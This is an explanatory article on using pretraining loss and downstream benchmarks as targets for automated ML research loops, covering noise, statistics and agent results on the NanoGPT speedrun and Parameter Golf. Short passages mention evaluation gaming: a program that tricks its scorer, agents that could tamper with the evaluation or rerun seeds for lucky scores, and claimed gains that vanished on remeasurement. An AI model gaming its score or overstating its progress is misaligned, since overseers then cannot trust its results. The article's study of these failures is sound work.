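# Pretraining loss and downstream evaluation as targets for automated machine-learning research

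## What is an automated research loop told to improve?

In automated machine-learning research, AI agents run the experiments that people use to improve AI models. An agent here is a language model that can read and edit files on a computer, run programs and read their output. Machine-learning research suits such agents unusually well because its experiments are programs. To test an idea about training, a researcher or an agent can change some code, run it and read a number at the end.

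In an automated research loop, an agent works without a person in the loop. It proposes a change, runs an experiment, reads a score and decides what to keep, then starts again from what it kept. The loop's target is the score, or the judgment used in place of one. A person normally chooses the target before the first experiment runs, and what the loop keeps depends on that choice.

### One turn of the loop

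Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository, is close to the simplest version of the loop. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent is told not to change it. The second contains the model and its whole training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by a person.

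Each turn begins with the agent editing the training file. It might raise the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The program then trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on a single GPU and prints a score for how well the model predicts unseen text. If the score improved, the agent saves the edit and builds on it. If not, it restores the old version. According to a walkthrough of the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent fixes easy bugs after a crash, gives up on fundamentally flawed ideas, and is instructed never to stop and ask a human for input. Karpathy expects about twelve turns an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

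Without the five-minute time limit, an agent could usually get a better score by training for longer. Under the limit, a bigger model gets through less text, and very different changes can be compared on the same terms. However, a faster chip does more in five minutes, so two people with different hardware can't compare results.

Other loops add record-keeping or more agents. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must log its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the compute budget before each run, and it tests one hypothesis at a time against the best design so far. *Athanor* (2026) applies the loop to the later stages of training, using a team of agents that read each other's measurements and notes and keep working while their jobs run. All of these loops still work by comparing a new measurement with an earlier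 one.

### Pretraining, post-training and downstream evaluation

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into them. The text needs no human labels, because the token that actually comes next is the right answer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent in information theory because the more probability a model puts on what actually comes next, the fewer bits it takes to record it.

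A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, partly by further training on example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. According to Sebastian Raschka in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), pretraining gives the model its knowledge, and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

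Jared Kaplan of Anthropic points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, the usual measure of text prediction, does not depend at all on the reinforcement-learning stage that follows pretraining. By Kaplan's account, that stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. An agent told to improve post-training therefore needs a target other than pretraining loss.

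An automated research loop can be told to improve a model's score on a downstream evaluation, which is any test of what the model can do or how it behaves, as opposed to how well it predicts text. These tests have little else in common. They include a maths exam with an answer key, an arena (a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers), and a score from a second model acting as judge.

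### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka's example for newcomers is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Say that was 0.05. The loss at that token is the negative natural logarithm, −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, as the bit goes with base 2). Had the model given "chocolate" a probability of one half, the loss would have been 0.69, and complete confidence in the right word would have brought it to zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this over all *N* tokens of a text:

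$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Some charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

Researchers measure loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training, because a model could predict its training text well just by having memorised it. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Choosing a different mixture would give a different loss. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of measurement, cautions that very common strings can dominate the average loss and obscure subtler differences elsewhere.

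A bigger problem is the *N* in the formula. Two tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the loss per token divides by a different number for each model. *Apples to Apples* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a tokenizer breaks text in a script absent from its training data into tiny pieces, down to single bytes. The token count rises sharply and the average loss per token falls, so the perplexity looks better even though the model hasn't learned the language.

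The usual remedy is to divide by the bytes of the text, whose number *B* is the same whoever cuts it up, and to convert nats to bits along the way:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\times\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token, while model B has a loss of 2.7 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4.0 bytes. B has the lower loss per token, with a perplexity of about 15 against A's 20. But over the same million bytes of text, A's total loss is about 667,000 nats and B's is 675,000, so A predicts the text slightly better.

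| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Tokens in a million bytes | 222,222 | 250,000 |
| Total loss (nats) | 666,667 | 675,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.962 | 0.974 |

Model B has a lower loss per token than model A, but it has to predict more tokens, so it predicts the text as a whole slightly worse. Used as a compressor, A would reduce the million bytes of text to about 120,200 bytes, and B would reduce them to about 121,700.

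Bits per byte is often described as neutral across tokenizers, but it is not perfectly so. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over every token in the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would give them all the same score. Instead, loss per token is lowest for the smallest vocabulary, and bits per byte on English web text is lowest at a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary already reflects which strings are common, which gives the tokenizer and model together a head start before any training. When one model encodes text in fewer bits than another, part of the difference may therefore come from its tokenizer.

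This is seldom a problem within a single research loop. *autoresearch* builds its tokenizer once, in the file that the agent does not edit, so every run splits the validation text in the same places and gets the same advantage from the tokenizer. It becomes a problem when an agent may redesign the tokenizer, or when someone compares models from different laboratories.

### Five properties of a target

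When people explain why a loop works on validation loss, they tend to use only an adjective or two, such as "clean" or "crisp". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the reward signal "scalar and unambiguous". Such words cover at least five different properties, and a target can have some of them without the others.

Cost is the simplest. It is the time and money that one measurement takes, which in a research loop includes the training run, because a model must be trained before it can be scored.

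Noise is how far the score moves when nothing of substance has changed. It comes from the random starting conditions of training and from the sample of test questions. Noise does more harm in a loop than in a single experiment because the loop keeps the changes that score best. Suppose an agent tries a hundred changes that have no effect, and their scores follow a bell curve. The best score will typically be about two and a half standard deviations above the average, and a naive loop will keep that change as a discovery. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for evolving programs against an automatic score, describes a similar problem, in which a run's scores creep upward by chance without real progress.

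Agreement means that competent judges would rank the same results in the same order. Disagreement is different from noise, though the two are easy to confuse. More data reduces noise but can't settle whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one.

Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In an example from the AlphaEvolve study, a candidate program gets a high score by returning an unexpected type of value that tricks the evaluation function. Resistance depends heavily on the set-up around the metric. According to the code walkthrough for *autoresearch*, only written instructions stop the agent from deleting the time limit or tampering with the evaluation, though the walkthrough describes them as sufficient for that set-up with Claude. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training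 Recipes* (2026) describes a stricter set-up, in which the agents write code and launch runs but the evaluator controls the measurement. This blocks tampering with the measurement but doesn't address test questions that have leaked into the training data.

The last property, validity, is whether the score tracks what people want. A score can do very well on cost, noise and agreement and still lack validity. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested their untrained models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The models' bits per byte on the correct answer labels ranged from 4.34 to 10.00, depending only on vocabulary size. Their accuracy was always 22.95%, because they chose the first option every time. The bits-per-byte scores are exactly repeatable, but the large gaps between them don't reflect any difference in how useful the models are.

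Schaeffer and Koyejo give a less absurd example using trained models. They took 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers, and compared bits per byte with benchmark scores. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise in the benchmarks could explain part of the weakness, although the least noisy benchmark showed the weakest correlation. The models differed mainly in their tokenizers, so the result has little bearing on cases where loss falls because a model is bigger or its data is better. Raschka, looking at successive OpenAI models, finds it "fascinating" how well their losses still correlate with perceived real-world performance, which is compatible with the tokenizer result.

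Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also lists five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, noise is low, and the score is continuous, so that it ranks solutions instead of merely passing or failing them. Most of these match the properties above, but Wei defines low noise as a check that correlates as tightly as possible with the quality of the solution, which makes validity part of noise, and his list leaves out gaming. The difference hardly matters for a sudoku, where a correct grid is all anyone wants, but it matters a good deal for a language model, where nearly every score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something else.

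Here are rough ratings for four targets. Several of the cells are open to argument.

| Target | Cost of a reading | Noise | Agreement on what is better | Resistance to gaming | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Low: minutes for a small model | Low | Near total: lower is better | High, if the agent cannot reach the test text or the scoring code | Good for text prediction, disputed for usefulness |
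| Maths benchmark | Low to moderate | Moderate | High: the answer matches the key or it doesn't | Moderate: questions leak, and models can drill the format | Good for short-answer maths, uncertain beyond it |
| Arena rating | High: many votes from many people | Moderate, and falls as votes come in | Low: voters have different tastes | Fairly low: length and flattery can win votes | Good for what voters like on a quick reading |
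| A researcher's opinion of a paper | Very high: hours of an expert's time | High | Low | Mixed: polish can impress, but a reader may catch a trick that no one foresaw | Possibly the best of the four, depending on the researcher |

Most of the noise in the maths row comes from the limited number of questions. A model that scores 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of questions alone, so a one-point gain may be due to chance.

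A target is crisp if it does well in the first three columns, meaning that it takes few resources to measure, has little noise, and leaves no dispute about which result is better. Validation loss is crisp, and a maths benchmark comes close. An ambiguous target is noisy or leaves room for such disputes. Neither label determines how a target does in the last two columns. The researcher's opinion is about as ambiguous as a target can be, but it may be the only one of the four that reflects whether the work was worth doing.

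### Why something must score every turn

A loop like Karpathy's runs twelve experiments an hour, or about 2,000 a week. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each result, they could judge only forty in a forty-hour week. Hiring more experts would help only to a limited extent, because each experiment starts from what the previous one kept, so the agent has to wait for a judgment before starting the next.

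In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, Karpathy says a person should supply an objective, a metric and some boundaries, and then leave the system to run. The Decoder reports in *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* that this advice applies only where objective metrics exist, and that Karpathy doubts models' gains on easily checked tasks will carry over smoothly to softer ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the same limit for systems like AlphaEvolve, which can do science only in a subset of the domains that have evaluators.

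Which domains have evaluators is partly up to people, because work done in advance can make checking easy, as Wei's essay points out. Once someone has written an answer key for competition problems or a thorough set of tests for a piece of software, each check takes almost no effort. This is hard to do for some questions. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. A research loop with that target would complete an iteration only every few years, however fast the agent.

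## Why is loss a less noisy signal than a benchmark score?

A fast research loop is not much use without a way to distinguish real gains from lucky ones. Loss makes this easier because it averages over millions of tokens, while a benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. Loss is also finer-grained, because each token contributes the log-probability the model gave it, while a benchmark question is usually marked only right or wrong.

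### How many questions does a small gain take?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that the test's makers could have drawn on. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

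$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a benchmark score is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 questions, about 4 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems), and about 9 points on the 2024 AIME (a maths competition with 30 problems). One extra right answer on the AIME moves the score by about 3 points.

When someone compares two models, both scores have errors. Researchers usually plan for 95% confidence, meaning a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is real. Together these require the true gain to be about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. If *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on one question and *δ* is the gain, then

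$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times V}{\delta^2}$$

If two models each answer their own random set of questions and both score near 50%, *V* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 39,000 questions per model. If both models answer the same questions, the ones they both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, *V* falls to about 0.1 and the number of questions needed falls to about 7,800.

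| True gain | Questions per model, separate samples | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 31,000 |

Few benchmarks are that large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and that one of them, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100. The number of questions can also overstate how precise the score is. In the reading test DROP, many questions share a passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage loses marks on several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled.

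Running the same model on the same questions again doesn't reveal this error. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model with different random seeds, in which the scores varied by less than half a point. The paper warns against using that figure to compare models, because the larger uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of a true-or-false test of 100 questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model gave the same answers on every run, the two-point gap would be no evidence that one is better.

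Some models' answers vary from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small maths benchmarks and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs.

### The same arithmetic for loss

Loss is also an average, taken over tokens rather than questions. The model card for *nanochat d24 base champion*, a small model trained on one consumer graphics card with Karpathy's open nanochat code, describes a full evaluation over 20,971,520 tokens. Suppose that two versions of a model typically differ by half a nat on each token, in either direction. Over that many tokens, the standard error of the difference in loss is only about 0.0001 nats. The same code runs a quicker evaluation during training over 524,288 tokens, for which the standard error would be about six times as large. Tokens from the same document are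 related, as are questions about the same passage, so the true errors will be somewhat larger.

Loss can also measure improvements that are too small to change which answer a model picks. If a change to training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.40 to 0.45, the loss on that answer falls by 0.12 nats. But if a wrong answer still has a probability of 0.50, a model that picks its most likely answer is wrong both before and after the change, so its score on that question stays at zero.

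### Seed noise

Training begins from random initial weights and usually takes the data in a random order, so two runs of the same code produce slightly different models. The resulting difference in their scores is called seed noise. It would remain even if the measurement were perfect, so more questions or more validation text can't remove it.

Loss also varies with the random seed. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes an entry in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 nats as fast as possible. Ten runs of the existing record's code gave a mean loss of 3.27941 with a standard deviation of 0.00145. This standard deviation is more than ten times the error from sampling text in the example above, so evaluating on more text would not have helped. For a much smaller model, *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0033 nats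 across five seeds. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes training seven extra models to find the source of such variation. The initial weights mattered quite a lot, and randomness later in training had little effect.

Benchmark scores vary more than loss does. Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* list seven runs of one training command in March 2026, scored on CORE, a combination of 22 evaluations. The scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Four runs beat the target, GPT-2's score of 0.2565, and three fell short. Anyone who ran the command only once had a fair chance of concluding that the recipe didn't work. Karpathy describes validation bits per byte, a measure of loss, as smoother than CORE when the dataset stays the same. In the next round, the CORE score easily beat the target, but Karpathy chose not to shorten training further because bits per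 byte had improved only from 0.71854 to 0.71808.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Most benchmark accuracies varied widely between seeds, even with the data order fixed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, as was accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage.

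Seed noise also affects later training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that variation between training runs was about twice the error bar people usually quote. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a self-training method based on majority voting changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on three seeds, so running only the first seed would have made the method look successful.

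The usual standard error, which is based on question sampling, does not reliably measure how much benchmark scores vary between training seeds. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Using a test based on question sampling, more of these pairs differed significantly than expected by chance on a question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag.

### Signal and noise on common benchmarks

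The standard deviation in the nanochat runs is about 2% of the CORE score, and in the speed contest it is about 0.04% of the loss. Comparing these percentages overstates the advantage of loss, because the losses of good and bad models also differ by small percentages. The relevant comparison is between the noise and the differences that people want to detect.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured signal and noise for 30 benchmarks. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. Measuring noise this way requires no extra training, and across benchmarks it correlated closely with the noise from different seeds and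 data orders.

Each benchmark was scored both by its usual metric, such as accuracy, and by the bits per byte the model needed to predict the correct answer. The second score is a loss computed on the benchmark's own answers. Both scores use the same questions, so comparing them shows the effect of the scoring method. The ratios below are for 25 models with about a billion parameters each, trained on different datasets.

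| Benchmark | Content | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Endings of passages | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | Short Python problems | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Minerva MATH | Competition maths | 1.9 | 88.6 |
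| GSM8K | School maths problems | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Average of 30 tasks | | 10.0 | 31.5 |

Even if 25 models were equally good, noise alone would put their highest and lowest scores about four standard deviations apart on average. The low figures for MBPP and the two maths benchmarks under the usual scoring are therefore no evidence that these benchmarks separate the models at all. The main reason is that models this small solve hardly any of the problems, and a larger model would get more informative scores. Graded scoring detects progress well before a model gets its first right answer. It added little on HellaSwag, where the usual score already worked fairly well. Heineman and colleagues also found that on benchmarks with higher ratios, the ranking of small models better predicted the ranking of larger ones.

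Miller gives a theoretical reason for the improvement. A right-or-wrong mark depends partly on which answer the model happens to produce, and using the probability of the correct answer instead removes that randomness. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the score by two-thirds. Asking each question twice and averaging the marks cuts it by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

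Miller does not recommend this method when the model reasons at length before answering. The method also rewards one particular wording, so a model that would write a different but correct program gets little credit. The score can also depend on vocabulary size as well as ability, as with Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models.

### Selection from noise

If a hundred useless changes are tested, the luckiest will seem to improve loss by 2.5 standard deviations, or about 0.0036 nats at the speed contest's level of seed noise. On a 1,000-question benchmark, if each useless change flips a random tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the luckiest will seem to gain about 2.5 percentage points.

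The number of false gains a loop collects depends on whether it remeasures its best version. If it reruns that version for every comparison, about half of all useless changes will appear to win. If it stores the best score so far and never measures it again, only about four in a hundred will, because each lucky win raises the score that the next change must beat. But an inflated stored score also blocks real improvements. A change that is truly one standard deviation better would beat an accurately scored rival 84% of the time, but would beat one whose stored score is 2.5 standard deviations too high only 7% of the time. An agent can also exploit the noise by rerunning the same training until it gets a good score.

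*AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, has a rule to avoid mistaking noise for improvement. It accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, reruns a smaller gain with a second seed, and rejects anything else. All its agents build on a shared best version, so wrongly accepting one change would spoil every later comparison. The rule still allows some errors because both scores are noisy, and two runs of identical code differ by more than two standard deviations in a given direction about 8% of the time.

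*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much a loop's own score overstates its real performance. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions, which the loop reused every time. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions the loop never saw. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements. In one test of GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, the gain was 18.8 points on a validation set of 16 questions, but the real gain was about 1 point.

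Reusing a test set causes a further problem, because each new proposal builds on what earlier scores revealed. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed REUSE, a procedure that shows the agent only which change was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. They tested it on a language model tuning a conventional classifier for 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were false, compared with none under REUSE.

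The tradeoff is lower sensitivity. With 10,000 test questions, eight proposals a round, 10% disagreement and a 5% chance of any error over the whole run, the paper's formula implies that REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, a gain has to be about 3.1 points to be reliably detected.

Stricter acceptance did not clearly improve the final system in either experiment. REUSE finished within 0.04 points of the best alternative, and Hu and Tang's stricter rules did no better over whole runs than keeping every apparent gain. This may be because strict rules also reject real gains. The main reason to be strict is that people can then trust the loop's record of what it found. To check the overall gain with fewer evaluations, people can score the starting and final versions on questions the loop has never used. In Hu and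 Tang's loops, 64 such questions removed the average bias using about a tenth of the evaluation budget, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Reducing the noise, and the cost

Paired comparison takes almost no extra work, since it only requires giving both models the same questions and keeping the results for each question. A loop that always scores on the same text or questions already gets the benefit. By Wang's figures, pairing reduces the difference needed to tell two typical models apart on HumanEval from 11 points to 8. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, but requires generating all those answers.

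Averaging checkpoints requires some extra evaluation but no extra training. Wang gives an example comparing two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. However, all the checkpoints in a run share the same initial weights, so averaging them doesn't remove the effect of a lucky initialization.

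Repeating training runs is the only direct way to reduce seed noise, and halving the noise takes four times as many runs. The entrants in the speed contest tried each idea once, dropped the clear failures and ran most of the rest eight times. Their winning version averaged a loss of 3.27865 nats over ten runs, 0.00076 lower than the old record's code. They report a p-value of 0.0014 for that gain, but that value fits a test of whether the new average is below the contest's limit of 3.28. The same runs give a p-value of about 0.2 for the gain over the old code. The old code does far worse, at 3.28316 nats, when it is cut by 30 steps to match the new version's length, so their change does work. But they would have needed nearly 60 runs of each version to detect a gain of 0.00076 nats with 80% power.

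That would take two and a half hours at about 80 seconds a run on eight GPUs. Some contests avoid the problem by ignoring small gains. The *record submissions* rules for OpenAI's Parameter Golf, for example, require an improvement of at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show it at p < 0.01. For bigger models, repetition soon takes too much compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for its experiments on 3-billion-parameter models, and could repeat only the configuration that mattered most to its conclusions, with three seeds for each method.

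## What have agents achieved with loss as the target?

Given little more than a score and a way to run experiments, agents have improved training code that skilled people had already tuned carefully. Most of the gains are modest. They come mainly from adjusting settings and combining known techniques, and some reported gains disappear when someone repeats the measurement.

### Two days of autoresearch

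In March 2026, Karpathy left a private version of *autoresearch* running for two days, with bits per byte as its target. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that it ran 700 experiments, about 15 an hour, and found 20 changes that helped.

The agent worked on a 12-layer nanochat model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. The larger model was tested on how long eight H100s (Nvidia data-center GPUs) take to train it to beat GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations. According to the nanochat leaderboard notes, the time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The new recipe used about 8% less text, so most of the reduction came from learning more per token and the rest from processing tokens faster.

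Many of the changes corrected oversights. The AI Corner describes three. Two involved attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The code lacked a multiplier that sharpens attention, so the model spread its attention over too many tokens. Some layers look back over only a limited window of tokens, and Karpathy had forgotten to tune those windows. He had also applied no regularization, which keeps parameters from growing too large, to a set of extra token vectors called value embeddings. Latent Space also reports changes to the model's initial weights and to the settings of AdamW, the optimizer that updates the parameters at each training step.

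A few days earlier, a person had saved more time on the same leaderboard by changing the dataset. The switch to ClimbMix accounted for most of a 27% drop, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A contributor suggested it after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. *autoresearch* could not have found this change because its agent can't edit the file that loads the data (techntrek, 2026). Removing that restriction would cause another problem, because changing the dataset can also change the validation text. It did with ClimbMix, so losses from before and after the switch are not comparable.

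In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code behind the public contest to reach a loss of 3.28 nats as fast as possible. He wrote on Hacker News that this round cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Most of the agent's changes were tuning, but it also added some new architecture. One useful addition was the smear gate, which mixes a little of the previous token's representation into the current one.

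### People and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

That contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, has a public record of every improvement since May 2024. Entrants train on eight H100s and may change the model, the optimizer and the low-level GPU code. The validation text comes from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

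METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records with help from Claude Code. One scale measured depth, or how non-obvious the idea was, from shallow (such as upgrading a software library) to breakthrough (a research contribution that others adopt widely). Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold in total. Because speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5.

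METR also recorded where each idea came from. Techniques imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, but a third of the later ones did, as the easy imports ran out. That early invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon is probably far more valuable outside the contest than its share of the speed-up suggests.

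Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted rather than invented. One agent system, Station, found that compiled code was silently ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random would include no inventions about one time in five. The public history also omits failed attempts, how much compute was used and how much the human partner contributed.

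Researchers have also run agents on the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 19 tasks, each requiring them to reproduce a known record starting from the previous record's code. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) turned the speedrun into a test environment in which beating the best known result would itself advance the field.

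In July 2026, METR (2026) published a test that measured six models' new progress against its cost. Each agent started from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model usage and 32 H100s. Whenever an agent claimed progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their final code was no faster than the code they started with. GPT-5.5's final code was about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8's about 1.5%, a saving of roughly one second.

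To compare this with human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and saved 9.8% in total. Using this and other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours of labor for each 1%, or about $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. METR calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

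These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people need $10,000 of labor for each 1%, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400. If they need only $1,000, both fall below $200. The human estimate leaves out computing costs, which were modest, and much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. The agents were also inefficient, with experiments accounting for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to make the gains cheaper but probably not much larger. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest models could produce different results.

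### Teams of specialist agents

Another way to get more out of agents is to run several at once and let them share results. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, each agent had a specialty, such as architecture or optimization, and all ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Before proposing a change, each agent read a shared log of earlier hypotheses, scores and crashes. People chose the specialties and the rules but did not intervene once the search began.

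The main test with loss as the target was Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for the lowest bits per byte from a very small model. The compressed model and its code must fit in 16 megabytes, and training can take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. Ten specialist agents started from a public record of 1.0810 bits per byte and reached 1.0722, a reduction of 0.81%. They made 900 attempts and kept 36. The first 200 attempts achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction.

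The shared log helped produce one successful change. An agent added a term called z-loss to the training objective and got a good score, but the submission was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. In a later attempt, an agent kept z-loss, saved the bytes elsewhere in the code and produced the new best version.

The study also ran shorter searches with other arrangements, each with 200 attempts.

| Arrangement | Final bits per byte | Improvements kept |
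|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared log | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared log | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One generalist agent | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten specialists without the log | 1.0774 | 3 |

Without the log, agents kept exceeding the evaluation time limit, a mistake others had already made. This happened in 61.5% of attempts, compared with 19% with the log. Each row is a single search, so the smaller differences between arrangements may be due to chance.

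The same study reports a much larger gain on NanoChat-D12, where agents had 90 minutes on eight H100s to train a 12-layer nanochat model. The target was CORE, not loss, and the score rose 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244. An agent first found that some attention layers were using slow code on the team's GPUs. Replacing it raised CORE to 0.1695 and revealed unused time within the 90 minutes. Later attempts used that time to train on more text, which raised the score to 0.2241 and accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total gain.

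### Repeated measurements and a reused validation set

Karpathy's 11% saving held up in repeated runs. The 24-layer model with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690 on CORE over five runs, compared with 0.2571 over seven runs of the old recipe, which used more text. If scores vary equally under both recipes, the gap is nearly four standard errors. These runs tested the 20 changes together, so they can't confirm The AI Corner's statement that every one of them was real.

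Some of the later Parameter Golf gains are harder to trust. The system kept any score better than the previous best, however small the difference. Between attempts 596 and 746, the best score improved by only 0.000005 bits per byte. Seed noise in the NanoGPT speedrun is roughly 0.0005 bits per byte, a hundred times as large. If Parameter Golf runs vary by a similar amount, the system could not distinguish such a gain from luck. The total reduction of 0.0088 bits per byte is much larger than this noise, but the study compared its final score with the public record and did not rerun the starting code on its own machines.

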